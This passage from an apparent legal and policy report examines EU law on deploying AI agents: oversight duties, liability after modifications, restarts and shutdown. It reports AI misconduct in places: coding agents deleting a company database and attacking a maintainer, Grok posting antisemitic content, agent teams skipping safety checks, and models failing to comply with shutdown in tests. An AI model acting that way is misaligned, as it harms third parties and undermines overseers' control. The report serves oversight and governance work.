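The delay happened because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. If a system is already on the market when its date arrives, the Act will apply only once its design changes significantly. The recitals extend this exemption to new copies of the same model, so an employer that installs a recruitment agent in 2029 might be exempt if the vendor first sold that version in 2027. Vendors update agents often, so many agents may lose the exemption quickly, although it is debatable whether a new underlying language model is a significant design change. Vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by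 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

Most ordinary business agents fall outside the high-risk category. A system is high-risk if it serves certain safety-related purposes in regulated products or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and justice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. A finance agent is high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, but not if it only processes invoices. Agents for customer service, coding, sales and research are usually outside the category, like the wholesaler's purchasing agent. The coding agents that deleted PocketOS's database and attacked the Matplotlib maintainer are probably outside it too.

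It isn't always clear whether a system is high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the vendor explicitly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

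Deployers of other agents still have a mild duty under Article 4 to support their staff's understanding of AI. As amended in July 2026, the article doesn't require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Must a deployer carry out the oversight that the vendor designed?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act puts the burden in the wrong place. Vendors must design for oversight and tell deployers how to do it, but deployers, they argue, "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They read the monitoring duty in Article 26 as only passive observation, followed by suspension if a risk arises. They accept that deployers must follow the vendor's instructions, but doubt that this clearly extends to setting up complex oversight. They find it odd that the Act requires so little of deployers, who are closest to what the system actually does.

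The wording of Article 26 gives deployers less freedom than this. Under paragraph 1, a deployer must take measures to ensure that it follows the instructions for use, and another part of the Act requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. If they require a person to approve every rejection, an employer that lets the agent send rejections by itself isn't following them. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That phrase would make little sense if the deployer could choose not to implement the measures, so the more natural reading is that it can choose only how to carry them out.

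The criticism applies more strongly to the content of the duty. Article 26 sets no maximum response time or minimum number of staff. It requires deployers to keep logs but doesn't expressly require anyone to read them. Because deployers monitor on the basis of the vendor's instructions, a vendor that writes only "monitor the system regularly" leaves them with very little to do. A vendor could also demand that a person check every output, knowing that few customers will manage it, and then point to the instructions whenever something goes wrong.

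The duty to suspend applies when a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk. A deployer that was ignoring the instructions could argue that the duty didn't apply, but it would then be admitting a breach of paragraph 1. A deployer that never monitors its agent will seldom have reason to think anything is wrong, so the duty to monitor matters more than the duty to suspend.

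The Commission may settle some of this in the guidelines that the amended Act now requires it to issue on Article 26. Enforcement will be up to regulators because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, the Act gives individuals no right to sue over a breach. An applicant harmed by an unsupervised recruitment agent would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

### The person who takes the blame

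Requiring a human overseer can do harm if the person can't oversee anything. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Others call such a person a "liability sponge", whose role is to absorb legal responsibility.

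Elish's examples come from older forms of automation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but the indicator on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the situation and received much of the blame. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to take over in confusing conditions. All 228 people on board died. Elish argued that the focus on the pilots' errors drew attention away from the automation, which had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at an especially difficult moment.

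An agent's overseer can end up in a similar position. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects 1,000 applicants a day and the employer tells one personnel officer to check every rejection. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer has 29 seconds for each. The officer will approve nearly all the rejections, and the employer can then say that a human made every decision. Article 14 requires vendors to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but that awareness won't give the officer more time to check each rejection.

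Gardhouse and colleagues make a related objection to Article 14 itself, which assumes that a person can follow what an agent is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. Agents may work too fast for that, especially when several interact, and some of their actions can't be reversed.

The best reply is that the duty in Article 26 falls on the deployer, not the individual overseer. An employer that allows 29 seconds per rejection has not provided the "necessary support", so it is in breach even if the officer also missed something obvious. On this view, the employer has to make the job possible. If a proper check takes three minutes, the employer needs seven officers, or it has to limit the agent to about 160 rejections a day for its one officer. If it can do neither, it shouldn't use the agent for this work. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can cost so much that it undermines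 the reason for having an agent. That is a commercial problem for the employer and doesn't justify blaming the officer.

Organisations can escape blame in practice even when they should be held responsible. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this distraction was the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their predictable loss of attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

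The driver bore some blame and, unlike the personnel officer, might have prevented the harm by paying attention. The case still shows the risk of relying on a person to watch a machine that nearly always works. A deployer that wants to treat its overseers fairly could record how many alerts each one received, how long they had to respond and whether they had the authority to stop the agent. These records would also help a court decide whether the failure was the overseer's or the deployer's.

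### Using agents to check other agents

If people can't keep up, a deployer might have other agents check the work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several versions of this, including having redundant agents check one another's outputs and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. For high stakes, they would add a human. But Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in a team can check less carefully than a single agent working alone.

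In their main experiment, agents used 400 synthetic patient records to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers then tested the software on 100 more records, 28 of them for patients with sepsis. The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 patients with sepsis, which would have brought the average cost to $1,445 even if nobody else was treated. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings.

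In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In the others, a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, which all ran on the same model and could not message one another directly. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models.

On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

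Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished software on real data, saw that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across all five models, the single agent's average lead of 24 points shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. They assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the study is good evidence that teamwork lowered safety but weaker evidence about why.

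Some obvious remedies failed. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Nor did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. These remedies were more successful:

| Change to the team | Average gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
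| Written safety specification from the project manager | 15 |
| One agent named as safety lead, with power to change any file | 26 |
| Specification and safety lead together | 32 |

Some models differed from the average. The group chat alone did not help Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and the safety lead alone did not help Opus 4.1. Only the combination worked reliably on all five models. The safety lead's role resembles the last two steps of monitoring, because one agent was assigned to check the finished system and had the power to correct it.

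A second experiment gave weaker support to this explanation. The agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles, most of which were misinformation, and accurate ones. Teams again did worse than a single agent, by 12 to 17 points on four models but by only 3 on Mythos Preview, which had shown the largest gap in the sepsis task. Testing, noticing and fixing explained 16% of the single agent's advantage. Combining a specification with a safety lead was again the most reliable remedy, but naming a lead without a specification gained less than 2 points on average.

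In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals on topics ranging from hospital cost management to evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap, and the other models showed a smaller or less consistent one. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command removed the gap on Opus 4.1.

All the models and two of the researchers were from Anthropic, and the agents were building things rather than supervising a live agent. The results may not carry over to an agent whose only job is to approve another's orders. But they give a deployer reason to test agents together, because a single agent's performance was a poor guide to how the same model behaved in a group. If the wholesaler had one agent forecasting demand, another choosing suppliers and a third placing orders, it could have a fourth check the finished order against recent sales, with the power to block it. A person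 would still have to read the alerts about blocked orders.

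## Changing an agent or giving it new work

A deployer that finds a fault usually changes the agent, for example by rewriting an instruction, removing a tool or lowering a limit. Deployers also change agents that work well, because they want them to do more. Any of these changes can introduce a new fault, and a large enough change can give the deployer legal duties that normally belong to the vendor.

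### Why earlier tests may no longer apply

A test shows how an agent behaved with one combination of instructions, tools, data, permissions and model. The deployer can change each of these, often within minutes and without editing the vendor's code.

| What the deployer changes | Example at the wholesaler | Possible result that earlier tests didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Never run out" replaces "keep four weeks' stock" | Large orders of goods that hardly sell |
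| Tools | The agent can now book couriers | Bookings for orders that a customer has cancelled |
| Credentials (passwords and keys) | A login to the live stock records replaces a login to a copy | Mistakes that alter real records |
| Data | A supplier's price list arrives in a new format | Prices per case mistaken for prices per item |
| Spending limits | €50,000 instead of €5,000 | A single bad order costing ten times as much |
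| Underlying model | A cheaper model | A different reading of an ambiguous quantity |

Changing one AI system can affect others that nobody changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital in which one AI system scores each patient's surgical risk, and others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. If an update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, the other systems may perform worse because their makers tested them on the old scores.

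A failure of Grok, a chatbot that xAI built and ran on the social network X, shows how much a few lines of instructions can matter. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company restored the earlier instructions, promised extra checks and, as IT-Online reported, began publishing the instructions so the public could comment on changes.

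Late on 7 July, a software update to xAI's chatbot, Grok, brought back some old instructions by mistake. They stayed in use for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler (PolitiFact, 2025).

xAI then ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. None of them mentioned Hitler or Jewish people, so someone reading them beforehand might not have predicted the result.

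xAI was both the vendor and the deployer, so nobody had to decide which company was responsible for the change. But a customer that writes its own instructions can make the same kind of mistake, and it can run the same experiments before the new instructions go live.

### How a deployer can become a manufacturer

Under the European Union's product liability directive, a company that only uses a product isn't liable for its defects. But Article 8(2) treats anyone as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available on the market or put it into service. An injured person can then claim from them for a defect without proving carelessness.

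Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification. If EU or national product safety rules set a threshold for the product, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee the change.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.

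How the vendor supplies the agent may determine which test applies. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has its own definition of substantial modification. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act usually covers software that customers install but not software that the vendor runs remotely. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. The vendor hosts the wholesaler's agent, so the directive's two conditions probably apply to that agent.

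Recital 39 sets a looser test than Article 4(18). The recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), would treat a change as substantial if it altered the product's intended functions, its compliance with safety rules or its risk profile. But a recital can only help to interpret an article, and Article 4(18) joins its two conditions with "and", so a change must meet both.

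The vendor writes the risk assessment, which gives it some influence over who later counts as a manufacturer. If the assessment covers a wide range of settings and uses, customers can change the agent more without becoming manufacturers. The wholesaler may never have seen the assessment. If an injured person sues both companies, Article 9 lets that person request the assessment from the vendor, but gives the wholesaler no right to request it from a fellow defendant.

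A change also has to be outside the vendor's control. The directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply updates, so the wholesaler could argue that everything it does to a hosted agent is within the vendor's control. That reading would exempt nearly every customer of a hosted product. A better test is whether the vendor controlled the particular change, because being able to send updates doesn't mean the vendor approved whatever a customer connected to the agent.

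It's also unclear whether a deployer that keeps the changed agent for itself puts it into service. If the wholesaler sold the agent to another firm, it would clearly be making it available on the market. But Article 4(9) defines putting into service as the first commercial use of a product that nobody has yet placed on the market, and the vendor had already placed this agent on the market. On that reading, a deployer could rebuild its agent completely without becoming a manufacturer, as long as it didn't supply the agent to anyone else.

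The recitals support a different reading. Under recital 39, a substantially modified product counts as new once someone makes it available or puts it into service. If the modification is a software update, recital 40 treats the product as made available or put into service when the change is made. The wholesaler's next order would then be the first use of a new product. This reading fits the directive's aim of protecting injured people. However, recital 40 may have been written mainly with vendors' updates in mind, and no court has decided the point.

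The directive normally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period once the modified product goes on the market. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that such a modification can also bring an older product under the new directive. An agent that the wholesaler bought in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if it is substantially modified in 2027.

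### The defence for parts that the change didn't affect

Under Article 11(1)(g), a deployer that becomes a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. This is fairly simple to prove for a machine. For example, a factory that fits a new blade to a cutter can show that a faulty motor caused a fire.

The parts of an agent are harder to separate, because the model reads the instructions and all the tool descriptions together. If the wholesaler adds a tool for booking couriers, the change could lead the agent to order the wrong gas valve, even though the two seem unrelated. The tool's description might emphasise fast delivery, which could lead the agent to prefer a valve that is in stock over one with the right pressure rating.

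The wholesaler could test this by repeating the order 200 times with the courier tool and 200 times without it. If the agent chose the wrong valve 31 times with the tool and 30 times without it, the tool probably didn't cause the mistake. If it chose the wrong valve 31 times with the tool but only twice without it, the defence would fail. The wholesaler can run this test only if it kept the earlier settings and the vendor still offers the same model, so it should save a copy of the configuration before each change.

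### How a deployer can become a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act concerns regulatory duties and doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
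- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The AI Act defines substantial modification differently from the directive. As Schnurr explains, the change must be one the provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

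Schnurr's example is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It's less clear whether extending the system to all the retailer's vacancies, or retraining it on the past year's applications, would count as one.

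| | Product liability directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agents affected | Nearly all commercial agents | High-risk agents, and agents that a new purpose makes high-risk |
| Main consequence for the deployer | Strict liability for certain harms to people | A provider's duties, including a conformity assessment |
| Position of the original vendor | Still liable for defects in what it supplied | No longer the provider of that system, but usually has to help the new one |

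That help includes technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. The vendor doesn't have to provide this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't appear to require the deployer to tell the original vendor about a modification, so the vendor may not know its role has changed.

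### Rewording a prompt

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has an instruction to buy "the cheapest suitable item", and the purchasing manager deletes "suitable" because the agent keeps rejecting bargains. The agent might now buy a gas valve with the wrong pressure rating.

The vendor sells an agent that customers instruct in their own words, so it presumably foresaw in its risk assessment that they would rewrite those instructions. Ordinary rewording is therefore unlikely to make the wholesaler a manufacturer. It's less clear whether the vendor must have foreseen this particular kind of instruction. Almost no prompt could be a substantial modification if the vendor only has to foresee that customers will write prompts, while almost any harmful prompt could be one if it has to foresee the exact wording. A court might instead ask whether the assessment covered instructions that weaken a safety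 check.

A cook burned by the valve could also sue the wholesaler for negligence, and deleting the word without testing the result would be good evidence of carelessness. Whether the wholesaler counts as a manufacturer matters more if it tested the new wording properly and something still went wrong.

Changing a vendor's settings raises a similar problem under the AI Act. In another of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to change how a hiring system weights its criteria and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code stays the same, but the system may now treat some groups of applicants differently. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor assessed the full range of settings it offered. If a vendor offers a setting from 0 to 100 but tests only 40 to 60, its customers face a risk they can't see.

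### Adding a payment tool

The agent orders goods, and the purchasing manager pays the invoices. The wholesaler then connects the agent to its bank so that the agent can pay them. The €5,000 ceiling applies only to the ordering account, so it doesn't automatically limit bank payments. The agent could therefore pay a false invoice for €40,000, even though it can't place a €6,000 order.

This is a bigger change than rewording a prompt, because the agent gains a new function. If the vendor's risk assessment didn't mention payments, the change probably meets the condition about performance or purpose. It is less certain to meet the condition about hazards. The directive doesn't define "hazard" and doesn't cover financial loss alone, so a court may decide that the risk of a false payment isn't a hazard.

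The tool could still increase a physical risk. When the manager paid the invoices, the manager might have noticed one for 576 butane cartridges and called the supplier before the delivery left. The wholesaler removes this last check by automating the payment.

Who supplied the tool also matters. A payment tool that the vendor presents as part of its product is within the vendor's control, even if another company made it. Under recital 18, a vendor doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. A tool that the wholesaler's programmer connects through a general-purpose interface is therefore probably outside the vendor's control. Many vendors list other companies' tools in online catalogues, and those tools fall somewhere between these two cases.

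The AI Act adds little here. Paying invoices isn't a high-risk purpose, so Article 25 wouldn't make the wholesaler a provider.

### Granting production credentials

A production system is the live system a business depends on, as opposed to a test copy. Suppose the wholesaler tested its agent on a copy of the stock records and now gives it a password for the real ones. The agent's instructions, tools and model stay the same, but if it deletes a record by mistake, the staff can no longer just make another copy.

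The risk has clearly increased, but the agent's performance, purpose and type haven't changed. The vendor also expected customers to use the agent on live systems, since that is why they buy it. This step is therefore unlikely to be a substantial modification, even though it may increase the possible damage more than any change of wording would.

A password that gives the agent far more access than it needs, like the one the coding agent used to delete PocketOS's database, is a harder case. The looser wording of recital 39 might cover it, because the extra access affects the agent's risk profile. But the vendor could object that handing over a password doesn't modify the product at all.

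Negligence law suits this situation better because it doesn't depend on whether the product changed. An injured person could argue that a careful deployer would have created a password that gave access only to stock records. That argument is weaker if the system offered no such password, although the deployer could still have decided not to connect the agent.

### Swapping the model

When the vendor replaces the underlying model, it controls the change, as with the silent update that led an agent to order too much butane. A deployer can also replace the model, often to save money.

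If the vendor's settings page offers three models and the wholesaler picks the cheapest, the change is probably within the vendor's control, because the vendor has supplied or authorised all three. In that case, the wholesaler wouldn't become a manufacturer, and the vendor couldn't argue in its defence that the defect arose after the sale. But if the page accepts the web address of any model and the wholesaler enters the address of one the vendor has never tested, recital 18 suggests that the vendor hasn't consented merely by making this possible.

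In that case, the wholesaler has replaced the component that makes nearly all of the agent's decisions, so it would struggle to use the defence for unaffected parts. Whether the replacement was a substantial modification could depend on whether the new model increased the risk.

An average error rate may not be enough to decide that. Suppose the wholesaler runs 10,000 past orders through both models, including 1,000 for gas parts. The old model makes 20 mistakes, two of them on gas parts. The new model makes only ten, but six are on gas parts, so it is three times as likely to get a gas part wrong. A deployer should therefore compare the results separately for goods that can injure someone.

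After a year of minor edits, the agent may also behave very differently from the product the wholesaler bought, even though no single edit was substantial. The directive refers to the product's "original" performance, which suggests comparing the agent with the version first sold rather than the version before the latest edit. Schnurr proposes that regulators consider periodic reassessments under the AI Act to catch gradual changes, while acknowledging the extra cost.

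Some agents also change their own behaviour by storing information and adjusting to feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted.

### Screening job applicants

The wholesaler advertises for a warehouse supervisor and receives 300 applications. The purchasing manager gives the agent access to the recruitment mailbox and asks it to choose the best ten.

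This change needs no new code, but it has the clearest legal effect of the five. Selecting job applicants is a high-risk purpose under the AI Act. Once the rules for such systems take effect, Article 25 would make the wholesaler the provider of a high-risk hiring system. The wholesaler would then have to carry out a conformity assessment and meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. For a single vacancy, it would be much easier for the wholesaler to read the applications itself or buy a system designed for hiring.

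The result could differ if the vendor had marketed the product as an agent for any office task. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a product could be high-risk from the start. The vendor would then already be the provider, and the wholesaler would have only a deployer's duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

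It's harder to say when occasional use becomes a new purpose. Schnurr describes personnel staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and sometimes to compare candidates, while still ranking them by hand. An agent might also start sorting applications by itself because it has access to the mailbox. Schnurr thinks Article 25 suits this situation poorly because nobody decided to give the agent that purpose.

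Even if the wholesaler counted as a manufacturer, the product liability directive wouldn't help a rejected applicant whose only harm was discrimination. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, which can apply regardless of who counts as the provider.

### The same system in a new place

A deployer can redeploy an agent without changing its settings or purpose, for example by using it at another site. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's offices, where an improved version did much better. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, where the new users found it easy to manipulate, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

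Hospitals provide larger studies of this problem. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American software company Epic, estimates which patients are developing sepsis. It only alerts staff, so it isn't an agent, but hospitals likewise had to decide whether the vendor's tests applied to their own patients.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They compared the model's scores with records of which patients had developed sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model caught 33% of the 2,552 cases. It issued alerts for 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those were false alarms.

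Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Part of the gap may have come from different definitions of sepsis and rules for when an alert counted, so the gap doesn't prove that the model worked worse simply because it was in a new hospital. But other independent tests also varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

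Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second is trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays across four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The model's accuracy still varied considerably between institutions, and it produced many false alarms. The study recommends that each institution test the model on its own patients.

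The simplest way for a deployer to follow this advice is to run a trial in which the agent proposes actions but can't carry them out. Before using its agent to supply hospital kitchens, the wholesaler could let it draft orders for a month while a buyer places the real ones. If the agent drafts 600 orders and the buyer would have rejected 30, the wholesaler can examine those 30 before similar mistakes cause a hospital to miss a delivery. A month may be too short to reveal rare faults, so the agent should have a low order limit when it starts placing real orders.

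It is uncertain under both the directive and the AI Act whether moving an unchanged agent to new work counts as modifying it. Either way, the wholesaler could be careless if it relied on results from restaurants to decide that the agent was safe for hospitals.

### Returning an agent to service

After an incident, the deployer knows of a danger it may not have known about before. Negligence law still requires reasonable care, but reasonable care means doing more when the danger is known. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by its size. Courts don't apply this formula mechanically, but it shows why a deployer has to take more care after an earlier failure.

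Before the night of the butane orders, the purchasing manager might have put the chance of such a mistake at one in 1,000 each month. A mistake would lose €18,000, so the expected loss was €18 a month, and a daily check costing €500 a month would have seemed excessive. If nobody fixes the cause, the chance of a repeat might be one in four, which raises the expected loss to €4,500. The check is now clearly worth its cost, even without counting the risk that another driver is burned.

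Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend them in some circumstances but sets no conditions for restarting them. The directive also has no specific rule on restarts. Like a recall, a vendor's decision to suspend an agent could be evidence in a later claim, but under recital 34 it wouldn't create a presumption that the agent was defective.

Fixing the last failure may not prevent the next one. xAI blamed unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions for incidents in February and May, as The Decoder (2025) reported. In May, it promised extra checks meant to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. In the July incident, the harmful instructions arrived through a software update instead. xAI then suspended Grok's account on a Tuesday and restored it that Saturday, according to Dataconomy (2025). A broader review in May might have looked for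 every way that instructions could reach the chatbot.

Information also has to reach the person who approves the restart. At OpenAI in July 2026, the leaders handling the outage had missed or misunderstood what another team saw in May.

A deployer that wants to be able to defend its decision later should record, before the restart:

- what the agent did, when it started and how the deployer found out
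- the likely cause, and whether staff could reproduce the failure
- what has changed since, and the results of repeating the failed task and a sample of ordinary ones
- other ways in which the same failure could happen
- who approved the restart, what they knew and what objections anyone raised
- which powers the agent has back, who will watch it and what would lead them to stop it again.

The wholesaler might find that its agent confused cases with cartridges, correct the product data and rerun the 50 orders that went wrong. If the agent gets all 50 right, the repair probably works for those goods, but the wholesaler should also test the agent on some products that suppliers sell by weight or length.

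Even when nobody can find the cause, the wholesaler could restart the agent safely by restoring only some of its powers. For example, it could let the agent draft orders but require the manager to approve each one. After a month without a serious mistake, it could exempt small orders of harmless goods. Orders for gas parts could still need the manager's approval until somebody explained the fault.

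## Deciding to stop an agent

The wholesaler usually has less time to decide whether to stop its agent than the week it can take to decide whether the agent is fit to run again. An alert may be false, but the agent may keep buying the wrong goods while somebody checks. The person on duty needs to know what the off-switch stops and how sure to be that something is wrong before using it.

### Four kinds of stop

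"Shutting down" an agent can mean several things, and a serious incident often calls for more than one of them.

| Measure | What the wholesaler does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Suspends the agent but keeps its settings and logins | Passwords and keys that still work |
| Revoking credentials | Cancels the agent's passwords and keys | A program that may still be running, and orders that suppliers have already accepted |
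| Undoing past actions | Cancels orders, returns goods and corrects records | An agent that may repeat the mistake |
| Permanent retirement | Deletes the agent's schedules, cancels its access for good and gives its work to somebody else | The log, which the wholesaler may need if anyone makes a claim |

It's usually best to pause the agent, then cancel its bad orders from an employee's own account. If the purchasing manager cancels 50 orders while the agent is still running, the agent may detect that stock is low and place them again. If the manager first revokes the agent's login, and only that login can cancel the orders, the manager has to telephone 50 suppliers. But if an attacker has stolen the agent's keys, the manager has to revoke them first, because pausing the agent doesn't stop the attacker from using them.

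### Why closing the program may not stop the agent

Suppose the administrator closes the wholesaler's agent at eight in the evening. Orders could still go out for any of these reasons:

- Queued jobs: the agent has already scheduled 30 orders for midnight, and the ordering system will send them whether or not the agent is running.
- Copies: a programmer set up a second copy to test a new supplier list and gave it the real ordering account.
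- Delegated sub-tasks: the agent had asked another agent to negotiate a bulk purchase, and that agent can accept an offer by itself.
- Live access keys: the agent had stored its key in a small program that reorders packaging every night.

Revoking the key would stop the packaging program and any copy or second agent that used the same key. It might not stop the midnight orders, because the ordering system has already accepted them. Some services also keep accepting a key until it expires, which may be an hour after the administrator revokes it.

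A deployer can find these gaps by rehearsing a shutdown. The wholesaler could queue a few harmless test orders, press the off-switch at 8 p.m. and watch the agent's accounts for a day. If the last order goes out at midnight, the stop took four hours, even if the control panel showed "stopped" within a second.

In tests, some models have failed to comply with shutdown, so a deployer shouldn't rely on telling the agent to stop. The deployer needs a control that works without the agent's cooperation, such as a way to block the ordering account.

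### When a stop is worth its cost

Stopping a sound agent wastes money, but leaving a faulty one running can waste much more. A simple rule is to stop when

p × L > C

- p is the chance that the alarm is real.
- L is the loss that stopping now would avoid if the alarm is real.
- C is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being real. Stopping the agent now would cost $2,000 either way, and would avoid a $50,000 loss if the alarm is real. The expected saving is 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000, which is more than $2,000, so the wholesaler should stop the agent. With these figures, stopping is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than a 4% chance of being real.

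The rule closely resembles the Hand formula, Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). On 4 January 1944, two men working from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C* in New York harbour. The lines soon failed, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs came with pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

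Under Hand's formula, the owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) multiplied by the gravity of the resulting injury (L). Hand thought it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. But he accepted that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and he left open whether anyone had to be on board at night.

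The *Anna C*'s owner recovered the full cost of the collision, because the bargee could not have prevented it. The owner recovered only two-thirds of the further loss from the sinking, because a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for help. Similarly, a deployer that didn't cause an agent's fault may still have to answer for damage that somebody on watch could have prevented. L in the stopping rule measures the same kind of loss, since it leaves out damage already done.

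Hand's P is the chance of an accident, which an owner estimates before deciding whether to keep someone on board, while the p in the stopping rule is the chance, estimated after an alarm, that something has already gone wrong. A deployer can therefore be careless either by having nobody on duty or by having somebody on duty who ignores a serious alarm.

### Why the deployer may keep the agent running

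The rule includes everyone's losses, but a deployer may consider only its own. Suppose the wholesaler would bear 30% of the $50,000 loss, and the rest would fall on suppliers and customers who couldn't recover it. The wholesaler's expected loss from leaving the agent on is 0.1 × $15,000 = $1,500. Stopping the agent costs $2,000, so the wholesaler keeps it running. This saves the wholesaler an expected $500 but leaves everyone together an expected $3,000 worse off.

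This is the economic case for making deployers liable. If the wholesaler had to compensate the suppliers and customers in full, its expected loss would be $5,000 and it would stop the agent. Partial compensation can be enough, because with these figures the wholesaler has a reason to stop once it bears more than 40% of the loss. If the suppliers and customers could recover half of their losses from the wholesaler, its share would rise to 65% and its expected loss to $3,250.

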